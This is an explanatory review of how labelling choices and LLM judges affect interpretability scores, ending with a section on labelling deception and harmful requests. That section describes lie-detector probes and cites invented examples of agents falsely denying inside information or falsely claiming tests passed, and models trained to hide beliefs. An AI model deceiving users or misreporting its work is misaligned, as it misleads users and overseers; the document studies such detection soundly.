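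Even within one task, a judge can pass overall and fail on particular concepts. One of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues used has five questions about photographs of skin lesions. When the questions were pooled, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six annotators. When they were tested separately, every model passed on the questions about colour, but the models struggled with those about shape, such as whether a lesion has an irregular border. Explanations of neurons cover thousands of concepts, and a test on 100 features may include each type of concept only a few times, so a judge could pass while being unreliable on one type, such as grammatical patterns.

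*AltRA-Test*, a successor from November 2026, also finds that the task matters most. It no longer requires the same people to label every text. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each text, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether agreement within the group falls. In its experiments on real data, language models passed in about half of the set-ups.

The original test also assumes that the majority is right when annotators disagree. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels in categories, the best possible judge always gives the majority label. If two annotators say that garden hens are pets and the third says they aren't, the test counts the third as mistaken. This makes sense if the third annotator was careless, but not if "pet" has two reasonable readings. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version for subjective tasks. They also note that a judge will probably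 fail if the annotators disagree a lot, which could alert a team to unclear instructions.

### Agreement about hypotheses

Some validation studies ask people to rate explanations but not to label texts. *From Input to Output* describes an agent that writes three hypotheses about each SAE feature: what activates it, what it makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are connected. For example, a feature might fire on "kitten" and promote "cute". Two of the paper's authors independently rated the hypotheses for 40 features.

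The two raters, both specialists with the same evidence, agreed on 92.5 per cent of the features about whether the proposed connection was plausible enough to pass, with a kappa of 0.826. They also labelled each connection as an equivalence, a shift to a different but related meaning, or a break with no coherent link. They agreed on only 70 per cent of these labels, with a kappa of 0.576. From these two figures, the agreement expected by chance works out at 0.29. With three labels, it can be below a third only if the raters used the labels at different rates, so they may have drawn the line between "related" and "unrelated" in different places.

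The agent had worked to satisfy one judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the team asked a second, GPT-5.6-Sol, to score the hypotheses again. The two judges agreed on 87.1 per cent of pass decisions about a feature's effect on the output and 80.4 per cent of those about the connection. The second figure may overstate how well the judges agree, because 80 per cent of features passed every test in the main results. If the rescored hypotheses passed at a similar rate, a second judge that approved everything would have agreed with the first about 80 per cent of the time. The judges' scores for the connection had a rank correlation of 0.649, so GPT-5.6-Sol was not simply approving everything, but without a kappa it is hard to say how far their pass decisions agreed beyond chance.

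Neither result measures the accuracy of concept labels. A rater can judge "words about cats" a plausible hypothesis without deciding whether a passage about lions fits it.

### Mistakes that people and judges share

Two raters can agree because they are both wrong. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, show how much error this can hide. Suppose people label 100 texts and get 10 wrong. A judge that is right about every text will agree with them on 90. So will a judge that repeats all 10 of their mistakes and adds 10 of its own, although it is right about only 80. One can't tell the two judges apart from the agreement figure without knowing how far their mistakes overlap with people's. Resnick and colleagues add that this can happen even when kappa is above the usual thresholds.

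Language models learn from human writing, so a model judge and a human rater are likely to make some of the same mistakes. A hurried rater and the judge might both label a text that only discusses flattery as an example of it. Researchers can measure the judge's real error rate when a fixed rule settles the label, as with spelling, but for flattery they can only compare the judge with other readers.

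For concepts like "pet", there may be no correct label. Resnick and colleagues recommend comparing a classifier with each rater separately and averaging the results in such cases, because a majority vote discards the disagreement. They recommend the same when a mistake on an obvious case does more harm than one on a borderline case. They also propose a more informative measure than pass or fail, called rater equivalence, which is the smallest number of people whose combined labels do better than the classifier's. A judge with a rater equivalence of two might be an adequate substitute for one annotator but not for a panel of five.

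### When more than one answer is reasonable

Agreement on a yes-or-no question can be misleading even when raters make no mistakes. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies ratings for which several answers are reasonable. A rater who considers both yes and no acceptable still has to choose one, and people and LLM judges may tend to choose differently.

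Suppose raters label ten texts about garden hens for the explanation "pets". They all think yes and no are both reasonable, but 80 per cent of them say yes when they have to pick. One judge also accepts either answer but always picks no, so it agrees with a typical rater 20 per cent of the time. A second judge accepts only yes, so it agrees 80 per cent of the time. A team that chose a judge by agreement would take the second, although the first interprets the concept as the raters do.

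Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, a task from outside interpretability. The judge they chose with the usual methods performed 34 per cent worse than the one they chose after allowing for several reasonable answers. They propose letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever both yes and no would do. The second option would be easy to add to most tests of explanations. If the two people in the study by Lasy and colleagues had been able to answer "maybe", their 29 disagreements might have turned out to be mostly shared uncertainty, which would call for a clearer policy on borderline passages, or mostly confident but incompatible readings, which would call for a clearer explanation.

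### When the judge changes

A judge's measured agreement with people applies only to the version tested, and commercial models change often. The most detailed evidence comes from another field, the grading of school essays. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Portuguese-language essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, along with 1,400 essays in English. On the Portuguese essays, the models' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest model's average score was 219 points below the most lenient model's.

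The study changed models five times, four of them from one version to the next in the same family. Every change shifted the scores, by up to 133 points. One model became unavailable partway through, after the provider classed it as legacy. Asking the same model repeatedly made its scores more stable, but on most of the essay sets they were still less accurate than a second trained human's.

A judge that labels texts yes or no has less room to drift than one that grades essays, but it can still be harsher or more lenient in how readily it says yes to a doubtful text. A more lenient judge would tend to raise recall. The little evidence from interpretability shows smaller differences. When Jin and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with the larger GPT-5, the average scores of five kinds of SAE fell by only 0.002 to 0.009. However, those scores came from mostly easy texts, on which two models have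 little reason to disagree.

Checking for drift takes much less work than repeating a validation study. Sunkavalli found that rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100. A team that grades explanations could keep a similar set of passages with human labels and run each new version of the judge on it. The set would need many borderline passages, because a change in leniency would barely affect the scores on clear ones.

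## How far labels move the reported score

A labeller that classifies 98 per cent of texts correctly can still halve the score of a perfect explanation. Suppose 100 of 10,000 texts contain a concept, and a unit fires on exactly those 100. The labeller accepts 95 of them, but also wrongly accepts 2 per cent of the other 9,900, or 198 texts. The unit fires on only 95 of the 293 accepted texts, so precision is 0.32, recall is 0.95 and F1 is 0.48.

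On a balanced test set of 100 texts that contain the concept and 100 that don't, the same labeller accepts 95 of the first group and 2 of the second. Precision is 0.98 and F1 is 0.96.

### Rare concepts

Let p be the share of texts that contain the concept, h the share of those that the labeller accepts, and f the share of all other texts that it accepts. For a unit that fires on exactly the right texts,

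precision = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f),

recall = h,

F1 = 2ph / (p + ph + (1 − p)f).

When p is small, (1 − p)f can be much larger than ph, because even a low error rate applies to nearly all the texts. The table keeps h at 0.95 and f at 0.02 and changes only p, how common the concept is.

| Share of texts with the concept | Correct labels | Precision | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 96.5% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
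| 4 in 14 | 97.1% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 1 in 100 | 98.0% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98.0% | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.07 |

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues select four in 14 passages for their activations. The last row is closer to ordinary text. According to Paulo and colleagues, the contexts that activate an SAE feature make up less than 0.01 per cent of those relevant to it.

Balanced test sets protect the score from labelling mistakes, but they also hide mistakes in the explanation. Suppose the labels are perfect and the unit fires on 95 per cent of the texts with the concept and 2 per cent of the rest. If 1 per cent of the 10,000 texts contain the concept, about two-thirds of the texts the unit fires on lack it. In the balanced set, 98 per cent of the texts it fires on contain the concept, so the explanation looks excellent.

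Rarity can also distort comparisons. With the same labeller, a perfect explanation gets an F1 of 0.89 if its concept appears in one text in 10, but 0.48 if it appears in one in 100. Larger SAEs tend to have rarer features. Paulo and colleagues found that, in a sample of 10 million tokens, about 30 per cent of the features in an SAE with 131,000 features fired no more than 200 times, compared with about 10 per cent in one with 16,000. If a judge labels ordinary text for both SAEs, its false acceptances will probably lower the larger one's scores more.

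Labelling mistakes can also raise a score, for example when a keyword rule grades a unit that responds to the same keyword. Suppose the concept is death and the 293 accepted texts are the ones that contain "die". Suppose also that the 198 mistakes among them are German texts, where "die" is an article. A unit that responds only to "die" would get an F1 of 1 from these labels and 0.48 from correct ones.

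### Correcting the score by hand

If people label a sample of the texts, researchers can estimate the labeller's two error rates and work backwards. Let R be the true recall, meaning the share of the unit's activity that really involves the concept. The labeller accepts a share h of those texts and a share f of the others, so the measured recall is

r = Rh + (1 − R)f, which gives R = (r − f) / (h − f).

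The same reasoning gives the true share of texts with the concept. If the labeller accepts a share q of all texts, then

p = (q − f) / (h − f).

Researchers know u, the share of texts on which the unit fires, without labels. The corrected precision is uR/p and the corrected F1 is 2uR/(u + p). For the labeller described at the start, r is 0.95, q is 0.0293 and u is 0.01, and both corrected scores are 1.

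The correction assumes that the labeller's mistakes are unrelated to where the unit fires, so it fails in the "die" example. It also needs very accurate error rates. If people check 200 texts without the concept to estimate f, they should find about four false acceptances. If they find two, the corrected precision is 0.49 instead of 1. If they find six, the formula gives a negative number of texts with the concept. The count will be off by two or more in about 45 per cent of such samples.

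It would be better to hand-label the texts that the labeller marked or the unit fired on. The example has 298 of these, and checking them all would uncover every mistake. In general, this check misses texts that contain the concept when the labeller didn't mark them and the unit didn't fire. But if the labeller catches 95 per cent of true cases whether or not the unit fires, there should be only about one such text for every 19 that the labeller caught and the unit missed. The check should include texts on which the labeller and the unit agree, because rechecking only the disagreements can raise the score but never lower it.

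### Deleting and adding labels on purpose

Making a metric insensitive to a few hundred false labels would also make it miss overbroad explanations, because these too add labels to texts on which the unit doesn't activate. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics for this weakness in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*.

Both tests start with the correct concept vector for each unit. The Missing Labels Test changes each yes to a no with a probability of one half, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test gives a yes to randomly chosen inputs until the number of yeses roughly doubles, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. A metric detects the change if its score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, falls by more than 0.001. To pass, it has to detect both kinds of change for more than 90 per cent of units, and also in simulations of ideal units that fire on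 anything from half of the inputs to one in 10,000.

The table gives the share of real units for which some of the metrics noticed, averaged over image and language models.

| Metric | Labels deleted | Labels added | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | yes |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | yes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | yes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | yes |
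| Recall | 99% | 0% | no |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | no |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | no |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | no |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 88% | 60% | no |

Cosine similarity is correlation computed without subtracting the averages. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, combines precision and recall at every cutoff for a graded label. Only these and the other three metrics at the top of the table clearly passed. Two more were inconclusive.

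Most of the failures come from rare concepts. For a unit that matches its concept perfectly, doubling the labels lowers accuracy by the fraction of inputs that contain the concept. If that fraction is one in 10,000, accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9999, because nearly all of the score comes from inputs where the unit is inactive and the concept is absent. F1 and IoU exclude those inputs, and F1 falls from 1 to 2/3 in both tests, however rare the concept is. Correlation includes them, but when the concept is rare the averages it subtracts are close to zero, so it nearly equals cosine similarity and falls to about 0.71.

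The errors in real explanations aren't random, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests with real categories, replacing each concept with a broader or narrower one from a dictionary of word relations. They call the results essentially identical. The same five metrics passed, but balanced accuracy detected the broader category for 65 per cent of units, whereas it had detected random extra labels for none. Random labels may therefore make some of the failing metrics look worse than they are in practice.

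A metric that passes can still perform poorly. Adding 1 to every activation in one set of units left cosine similarity barely able to rank correct explanations above wrong ones. Correlation was unaffected, and it was also the best metric overall at this ranking task.

A metric that passes is as sensitive to a labeller's mistakes as to an explanation's. The labeller at the start of this section added 198 false labels to a concept with 100 true cases, about twice as many as the Extra Labels Test would add. An F1 of 0.48 could therefore mean either that the explanation is much too broad or that it is perfect and the labeller is wrong about one text in 50.

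### Where to cut a rubric

When a judge rates texts on a scale, researchers have to decide which ratings count as a yes, and that choice can change the number of yes labels as much as the Extra Labels Test does. In the comparison where GPT-4o rated more texts 1 than 2, Puri and colleagues would have had 2.3 times as many yes labels if they had also counted the 1s. With these proportions, a unit that fired on exactly the texts rated 2 would have an F1 of 1 if only the 2s counted as a yes, and 0.61 if the 1s did too.

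The cutoff can also change which of two units looks better. In this invented example, both units have the same concept as their explanation, and a judge rates 1,000 texts for that concept from 0 to 3.

| Rating | Texts | Unit A fires on | Unit B fires on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 18 | 10 |
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| 0 | 850 | 4 | 0 |

| Ratings that count as yes | F1 of unit A | F1 of unit B |
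|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 2 and 3, with texts rated 1 dropped | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Unit B wins under the two stricter rules and unit A under the other two, although every rating is the same throughout.

Default settings can determine which ratings count as a yes without anyone noticing. Oikarinen and colleagues rescale labels to between 0 and 1 and count 0.5 or higher as a yes. On a scale from 0 to 2, the middle rating becomes 0.5 and would count as a yes, whereas Puri and colleagues discard it. Correlation can use the ratings without a cutoff, but then it treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 2 to 3. The simplest safeguard is to report the score at every cutoff, which needs no new labels.

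### Rerunning the whole pipeline

Labels are only one of the things that can move a score. The broadest measurements of the others come from van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They scored SAE features of two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, with four metrics: simulation, detection, fuzzing and the purity score of Puri and colleagues. They then changed one part of the procedure at a time:

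- the corpus (two collections of general text, Wikipedia, or program code)
- the draw, meaning which ten of a feature's 100 strongest examples the explainer sees (five random draws)
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording of the explanation (the original and three paraphrases)

For each change, they calculated an intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features).

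It is 1 if every feature keeps the same score whatever the researchers change. It is about 0 if two scores of the same feature are no more alike than the scores of two different features, and estimates can fall slightly below 0. Van der Ben and colleagues call values under 0.5 poor and values of 0.75 or more good. In each cell below, the first figure is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
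|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

A feature for program code may have a clear meaning in code and none in Wikipedia, so a low figure for the corpus isn't always a fault. But the choice of texts drawn is arbitrary and should hardly affect the score. For one feature, five draws led to nearly identical explanations, yet the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score stayed at 0.65.

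Simulation's average score over all Pythia features also varied oddly, from 0.52 for one draw to −0.12 for another. Chance variation in individual features should almost cancel out over more than 200 of them, so something must have affected most features at once. The printed prompt also has the judge give one number per text, although the paper describes simulation as working token by token. If the correlations were calculated from one number per text, they will be much noisier than those of Bills and colleagues. The poor result may therefore reflect this version of simulation more than simulation in general.

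Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three SAE designs. The design accounted for 0 to 3 per cent of the variance in seven of the eight combinations of model and metric. The exception was detection on Apertus, where the figure is 11 per cent in the main text and 15 per cent in an appendix. They conclude that differences between published scores may reflect the procedure more than the SAEs.

The warning is reasonable, but the percentages are hard to interpret. Those for the four changes and the SAE design add up to about 100, which leaves no room for lasting differences between features. Noise in individual scores also matters less when researchers compare averages. The average detection score on Pythia ranged only from 0.61 to 0.63 across the five draws, so it could reveal a moderate difference between two SAEs even though the draw reshuffles their best features. Noise is a bigger problem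 for researchers who want to pick out the ten best features. For every metric except fuzzing, the top-ten lists from different draws overlapped about as much as random lists would.

### Changing only the labeller

Gemini Flash was the judge in all these runs, so the study doesn't measure how much the scores depend on the choice of labeller. The paraphrase test comes closest, because it changes only the wording of the explanation and keeps the texts and activations the same, so any change in the score should come from the judge's answers. Detection scores were consistent across paraphrases, with ICCs of 0.82 and 0.93. Fuzzing scores were not, perhaps partly because their averages on Pythia were between 0.53 and 0.57, close to the chance level of 0.5, which leaves few real differences between features to preserve. However, Gemini Flash also wrote the paraphrases, and another model's wording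 might have changed its answers more.

Studies that replace the judge give mixed results. Average scores barely changed when Jin and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5, but the two judges Chen tested on ordinary web text reached correlations of 0.331 and 0.194 using the same explanations. Those judges also produced their predictions in different ways, so the difference between the models may not explain the whole gap. Van der Ben and colleagues report that Paulo and colleagues found lower detection and fuzzing scores with smaller judges. *From Input to Output* also used a second judge, but to rate hypotheses about features, not to label texts.

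All of these replace one language model with another. No interpretability study seems to have had a fixed rule, several people and several models label the same texts for the same explanations. Such a study would show whether the kind of labeller changes only the level of the scores or also the ranking of the features.

### What social scientists found

Social scientists also use language models to label texts, and they have measured the consequences more thoroughly. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they compared the conclusion from the model's labels with that from human labels of the same texts.

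The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31 per cent of the time and small ones about half the time, while random guessing would do so about 63 per cent of the time. The models are from the generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3, so current ones would probably do better. But Baumann and colleagues had removed the texts on which human annotators disagreed, which made the task easier than labelling every text.

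The models led to a wrong conclusion most often, nearly 70 per cent of the time, when the result was close to the threshold of statistical significance. In interpretability, the closest parallel is a small difference between the average scores of two SAE designs. Agreement between the human annotators didn't predict the rate of wrong conclusions. By deliberately choosing among the models and a handful of paraphrased prompts, the team could also produce a significant effect for 94 per cent of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none.

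Baumann and colleagues tried 21 ways of using human labels to reduce these errors. Some statistical methods, which use a hand-labelled sample to estimate and remove a model's bias, brought false positives down to the intended level but increased the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. The correction formulas for recall and precision have the same weakness, since they replace a biased score with a very uncertain one. Using 100 human labels and no model kept false positives to around 10 per cent. This would work less well for most explanations of neurons, because 100 random texts contain, on average, one example of a concept found in 1 per cent of texts.

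Interpretability papers rarely make such corrections. The main exception is the crowd study by Oikarinen and colleagues, which allows for a 13 per cent error rate when combining people's votes. Its method assumes that raters wrongly accept and wrongly reject images equally often, and it requires an estimate of how common the concept is. If that estimate is 1 per cent for every image, an image that both raters accept gets a label of only 0.31. In the 2025 version, replacing this estimate with SigLIP's raised the best method's mean correlation on one image classifier from 0.151 to 0.238, using the same votes. The ranking of the five methods stayed the same on that classifier, but the second and third methods swapped places on the other.

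Van der Ben and colleagues propose a checklist of details that every paper should report, including the corpus, the number of draws and the name of the explainer. The checklist omits the judge and the judge's prompt. An overall agreement figure would not be enough to correct a published score, because wrongly accepting a text affects the score very differently from wrongly rejecting one. The labeller at the start made 203 mistakes, and at least 103 of them must have been wrong acceptances, since only 100 texts contained the concept. Papers should therefore report separately how often the labeller accepts texts with the concept and how often it accepts texts without it.

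## Labels for deception and harmful requests

A labeller's error rate is measured against a definition of the concept, but researchers disagree about how to define some of the concepts that matter most to safety. When an SAE feature described as "deception" is inactive, whether a company can conclude that the model isn't deceiving anyone depends on which texts count as deception.

Templeton and colleagues found features related to lying and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned against inferring much from their existence. A model that knows about lies may be unable to lie, or may be able to but never do it. The four invented texts below are all written by a model.

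| Text | About lying | False | Meant to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate summary of a novel in which a butler lies to the police | yes | no | no |
| "The capital of Australia is Sydney", from a model that has it wrong | no | yes | no |
| "I had no inside information", from a trading agent that did | no | yes | yes |
| "I tested it on three machines", from a coding agent that saw it fail on all three | no | no | yes |

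A unit that fired on only the last two texts would have an F1 of 0 if "deception" means text about lying, 0.5 if it means false statements, and 1 if it means an intent to mislead.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception by intent, as systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. They argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to test a detector for it, because nobody can label examples of it with confidence.

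### Instructions as labels

Most work on detecting deception uses probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. A probe learns whatever distinction its training labels make, unlike an SAE feature, which exists before anyone labels the texts.

One widely tested probe, which Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025, gets its labels without anyone judging a text. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model is told to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, and is then given the same factual statement in both cases, such as one about the blue whale. The label is the instruction, so the training examples don't need to contain any lies. The method also ignores the last five tokens so that the probe can't learn from whether the statement is true.

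Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes of this type, varying the instructions, facts, layer and tokens used. The instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance and the facts for 2.5 per cent. Choosing a pair of instructions amounts to choosing a definition of deception, since some pairs contrasted the full truth with part of it and others contrasted plain statements with exaggeration.

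With the original instructions, AUC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 across ten test sets. The lowest figure was on part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie about facts they know. The probe usually rated honest answers there as more deceptive than dishonest ones. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who has to protect the company's reputation, but it answers truthfully about faulty software on the 737 MAX. The probe flagged this answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A probe trained with instructions about overt lies correctly classified the same answer as honest.

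Choosing the best of 16 types of deception for each test set raised the mean AUC from 0.689 to 0.797. Some of that gain comes from choosing after seeing the results.

### When the model plays a part

Role-play is an easy way to get a model to say false things, but it makes the labels debatable. Smith and colleagues discuss a MASK prompt in which the model plays a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro began its reply by describing the agent snapping to attention, then assured the President that all the documents were secure. Under MASK's rules, the reply counts as dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in that situation. It may have been writing fiction, and writing a character who lies is not an attempt to deceive the reader.

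von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, count such replies as lies. In their definition, a model lies when it contradicts what it believes as the default assistant, even if the character it is playing would agree with the statement. Their reason is practical: the user reads the same falsehood either way. They had three models answer factual yes-or-no questions, both as the ordinary assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the three models, judged whether the answers matched the facts, and the first author checked every answer they kept. Once one accepts the definition, these labels leave little to argue about.

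Most earlier probes did well at first, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.94. But all the false answers followed a character prompt and all the true ones followed the ordinary prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting role-play. The researchers therefore placed both the true and false answers after the same character prompt.

In this harder test, which answer counts as a lie depends on the definition of lying. If lying means contradicting what the character believes, a flat-earther who calls the Earth round is lying. Under this definition, every label is reversed, and each AUC becomes 1 minus its previous value. The middle column below gives the published results for Llama 3.3 70B, and the last column is calculated from them.

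| What the labels in the probe's training data were based on | AUC by the assistant's beliefs | AUC by the character's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.438 | 0.562 |
| An instruction to be honest or to lie, followed by the question "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 0.672 |
| Short role-plays with a reason to be truthful or to deceive | 0.819 | 0.181 |
| Whether a simple statement is true | 0.885 | 0.115 |
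| The same, with added answers that follow an instruction to be wrong | 0.976 | 0.024 |

The "Did you lie?" probe is worse than guessing by one definition of lying and moderately good by the other. In the easier test, the AUC would be undefined if lies were labeled by the character's beliefs, because neither the assistant nor the flat-earther contradicts its own beliefs and no text would count as a lie.

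The last row is the probe that von Klinski and colleagues built, partly to separate honesty from obedience. In one of their tests, the model has to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The possible answers are "(13)", which is true but uses the wrong brackets, and "[11]", which is false but follows the instruction. On questions like this, all but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the false answer as more honest, and the exception had scores that were reversed on other tests too. The new probe made no such mistakes, which is expected because its training data included false answers that followed instructions.

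### Finding out what a model believes

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a common definition of lying as saying something false while believing otherwise. This leaves out intent, but the labeller still has to know what the model believes, which Smith and colleagues think is often just as hard. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very difficult to convince the model otherwise, so the prompt may have changed its belief. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have no relevant belief and simply be reacting to the name.

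Researchers often ask a model the same question in a neutral setting and then again under pressure. If it answers correctly the first time and wrongly the second, they label the second answer a lie. Part of Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, does this with multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Cooney and colleagues had another language model check the answers marked as correct. It disagreed with 13 per cent of the labels on honest samples and 34 per cent of those on lies. If all the disputed lies were honest answers, a perfect detector would catch only 66 per cent of the supposed lies. But the checker also makes mistakes. In another team's version of the data, it marked only one label as outright incorrect, and Cooney and colleagues think that label was correct.

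To get better evidence of belief, they trained 13 models to hide something and kept only the answers where the model's written reasoning showed what it believed. One model writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female, then tells her it has no information about her gender.

The probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 when a prompt had told the model to lie, but only 0.52 on these models. The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the labels came from the same reasoning. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so a test set built this way can contain only lies that its makers could detect.

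### Harmful prompts and harmful answers

Harmful requests may be hard to label even though a labeller can read them, because the label may apply to the request or to what the model does with it. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues treat "How can I get into my neighbor's Wi-Fi without the password?" as a harmful prompt, but if the model refuses, the exchange is safe. They sent 6,000 prompts to seven models and had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judge whether each answer complied with a malicious intent. Its judgements agreed with the prompts' original dataset labels on 50.46 per cent of 41,944 exchanges, with a kappa of 0.06.

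Their figures imply that about 22,200 exchanges began with a malicious prompt and that about 1,490 of those ended in a harmful answer. A probe that recognised malicious prompts perfectly would therefore raise an alarm before about 97 per cent of the harmful answers, but a harmful answer would follow only 7 per cent of its alarms.

Some of the disagreement comes from mixing two meanings of "malicious". Only 520 of the 3,178 malicious prompts come from a collection of harmful instructions. The rest are prompt injections, which try to override a model's instructions and may not ask for anything dangerous. The models also differ. 509 of the prompts got a harmful answer from at least one of the seven models, but only 18 got one from all seven.

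Two people labelled a sample of 1,050 answers. One marked 161 as harmful and the other marked 103, and they agreed on 92.6 per cent of the answers. A classifier that reproduced the first person's labels exactly would therefore have an F1 of only 0.70 when graded against the second person's.

Mishra and colleagues also tested existing safety classifiers, which take text as input instead of activations. One of them, Llama Guard, had an F1 of 0.25 against the judge's labels, and 0.81 after retraining on those labels. Some of the improvement may come from better handling of this kind of data, but Llama Guard had also originally learned a different definition of harm.

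### Why people disagree about harm

The same question about fatal doses can come from a nurse or a poisoner, and a labeller usually sees only the question. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to write down what the user was trying to achieve before rating the harm. They used 1,275 prompts from an existing dataset, chosen because a classifier was unsure about them. Cohen's kappa between annotators was 0.55, and the new labels matched the original ones on 72 per cent of the prompts. A probe that had learned the original labels perfectly would therefore be wrong on 28 per cent of these prompts when graded against the new labels. The two sets of labels would probably match far more often on ordinary requests.

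Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes of disagreement:

- Annotators misunderstand the task, for example by rating the whole exchange when the instructions ask only about the answer.
- The policy is unclear. A ban on "offensive language" doesn't settle whether a lesson may quote it.
- Annotators have different values.

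Better training helps when labelers disagree because of a misunderstanding, and clearer wording helps when the policy is unclear. When they disagree because their values differ, someone has to decide whose view counts. A majority vote treats all three kinds of disagreement the same way. Oesterling and colleagues add that clarifying a policy often means choosing between values too.

Labels depend partly on who the annotators are. *PluriHarms* (2026) reports small but systematic effects from combinations of annotators' traits and the kinds of harm in a prompt. For *DisaBench* (2026), a benchmark of harms to disabled people, each annotator gave the highest ratings to categories close to their own disability. Annotators disagreed about 143 of 525 answers. The harm rate was 17.5 per cent when those answers were left out and 23.6 per cent when a fifth person settled them. It would have been 13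 per cent if every disputed answer had been counted as safe, and 40 per cent if all had been counted as harmful.

When a probe is reported to detect harmful requests with 90 per cent accuracy, this means that its classifications match 90 per cent of the labels that particular people, or a particular judge, gave to one set of prompts under one policy.

### When a rough label is good enough

Someone who wants a warning system may not need to settle these questions. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope" for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that a detector helps auditors find problems, even if it responds to general misbehaviour that tends to accompany lying. The strong hope is that it supports claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95 per cent confidence.

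For the weak hope, a moderately accurate probe can still be very useful. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught 96 per cent of deceptive answers in a role-play test, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Cooney and colleagues found an apparent error in how the code set the alarm threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2 per cent. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is deceptive and that the probe performs as well as it did in the corrected test. In a million answers, it would flag 732 deceptive ones and 9,990 others. Only about 7 per cent of the flagged answers would be deceptive, but auditors could find nearly three-quarters of all deceptive answers by reading about 1 per cent of the total.

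That calculation assumes that the false-alarm rate measured on answers to ordinary instructions holds in real use. Natarajan and colleagues found that the original probe flagged a lot of harmless fiction, so a storytelling service would get more false alarms. The service could measure its own rate on its traffic without settling whether fiction is deceptive. Estimating how many deceptive answers the probe misses is harder, because that requires labelled examples of the kinds of deception that occur in real use.

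Smith and colleagues agree that detecting specific bad behaviour in current models is a useful goal in itself. They object to relying on a detector for high-stakes decisions, such as pausing a deployment, without evidence that it works on strategic deception. A rough label is also not enough to explain what a probe responds to. A probe that rates "[11]" as more honest than "(13)" might still detect models that lie against their instructions, but if it didn't flag a model that was following its instructions, that would not be evidence that the model was telling the truth.
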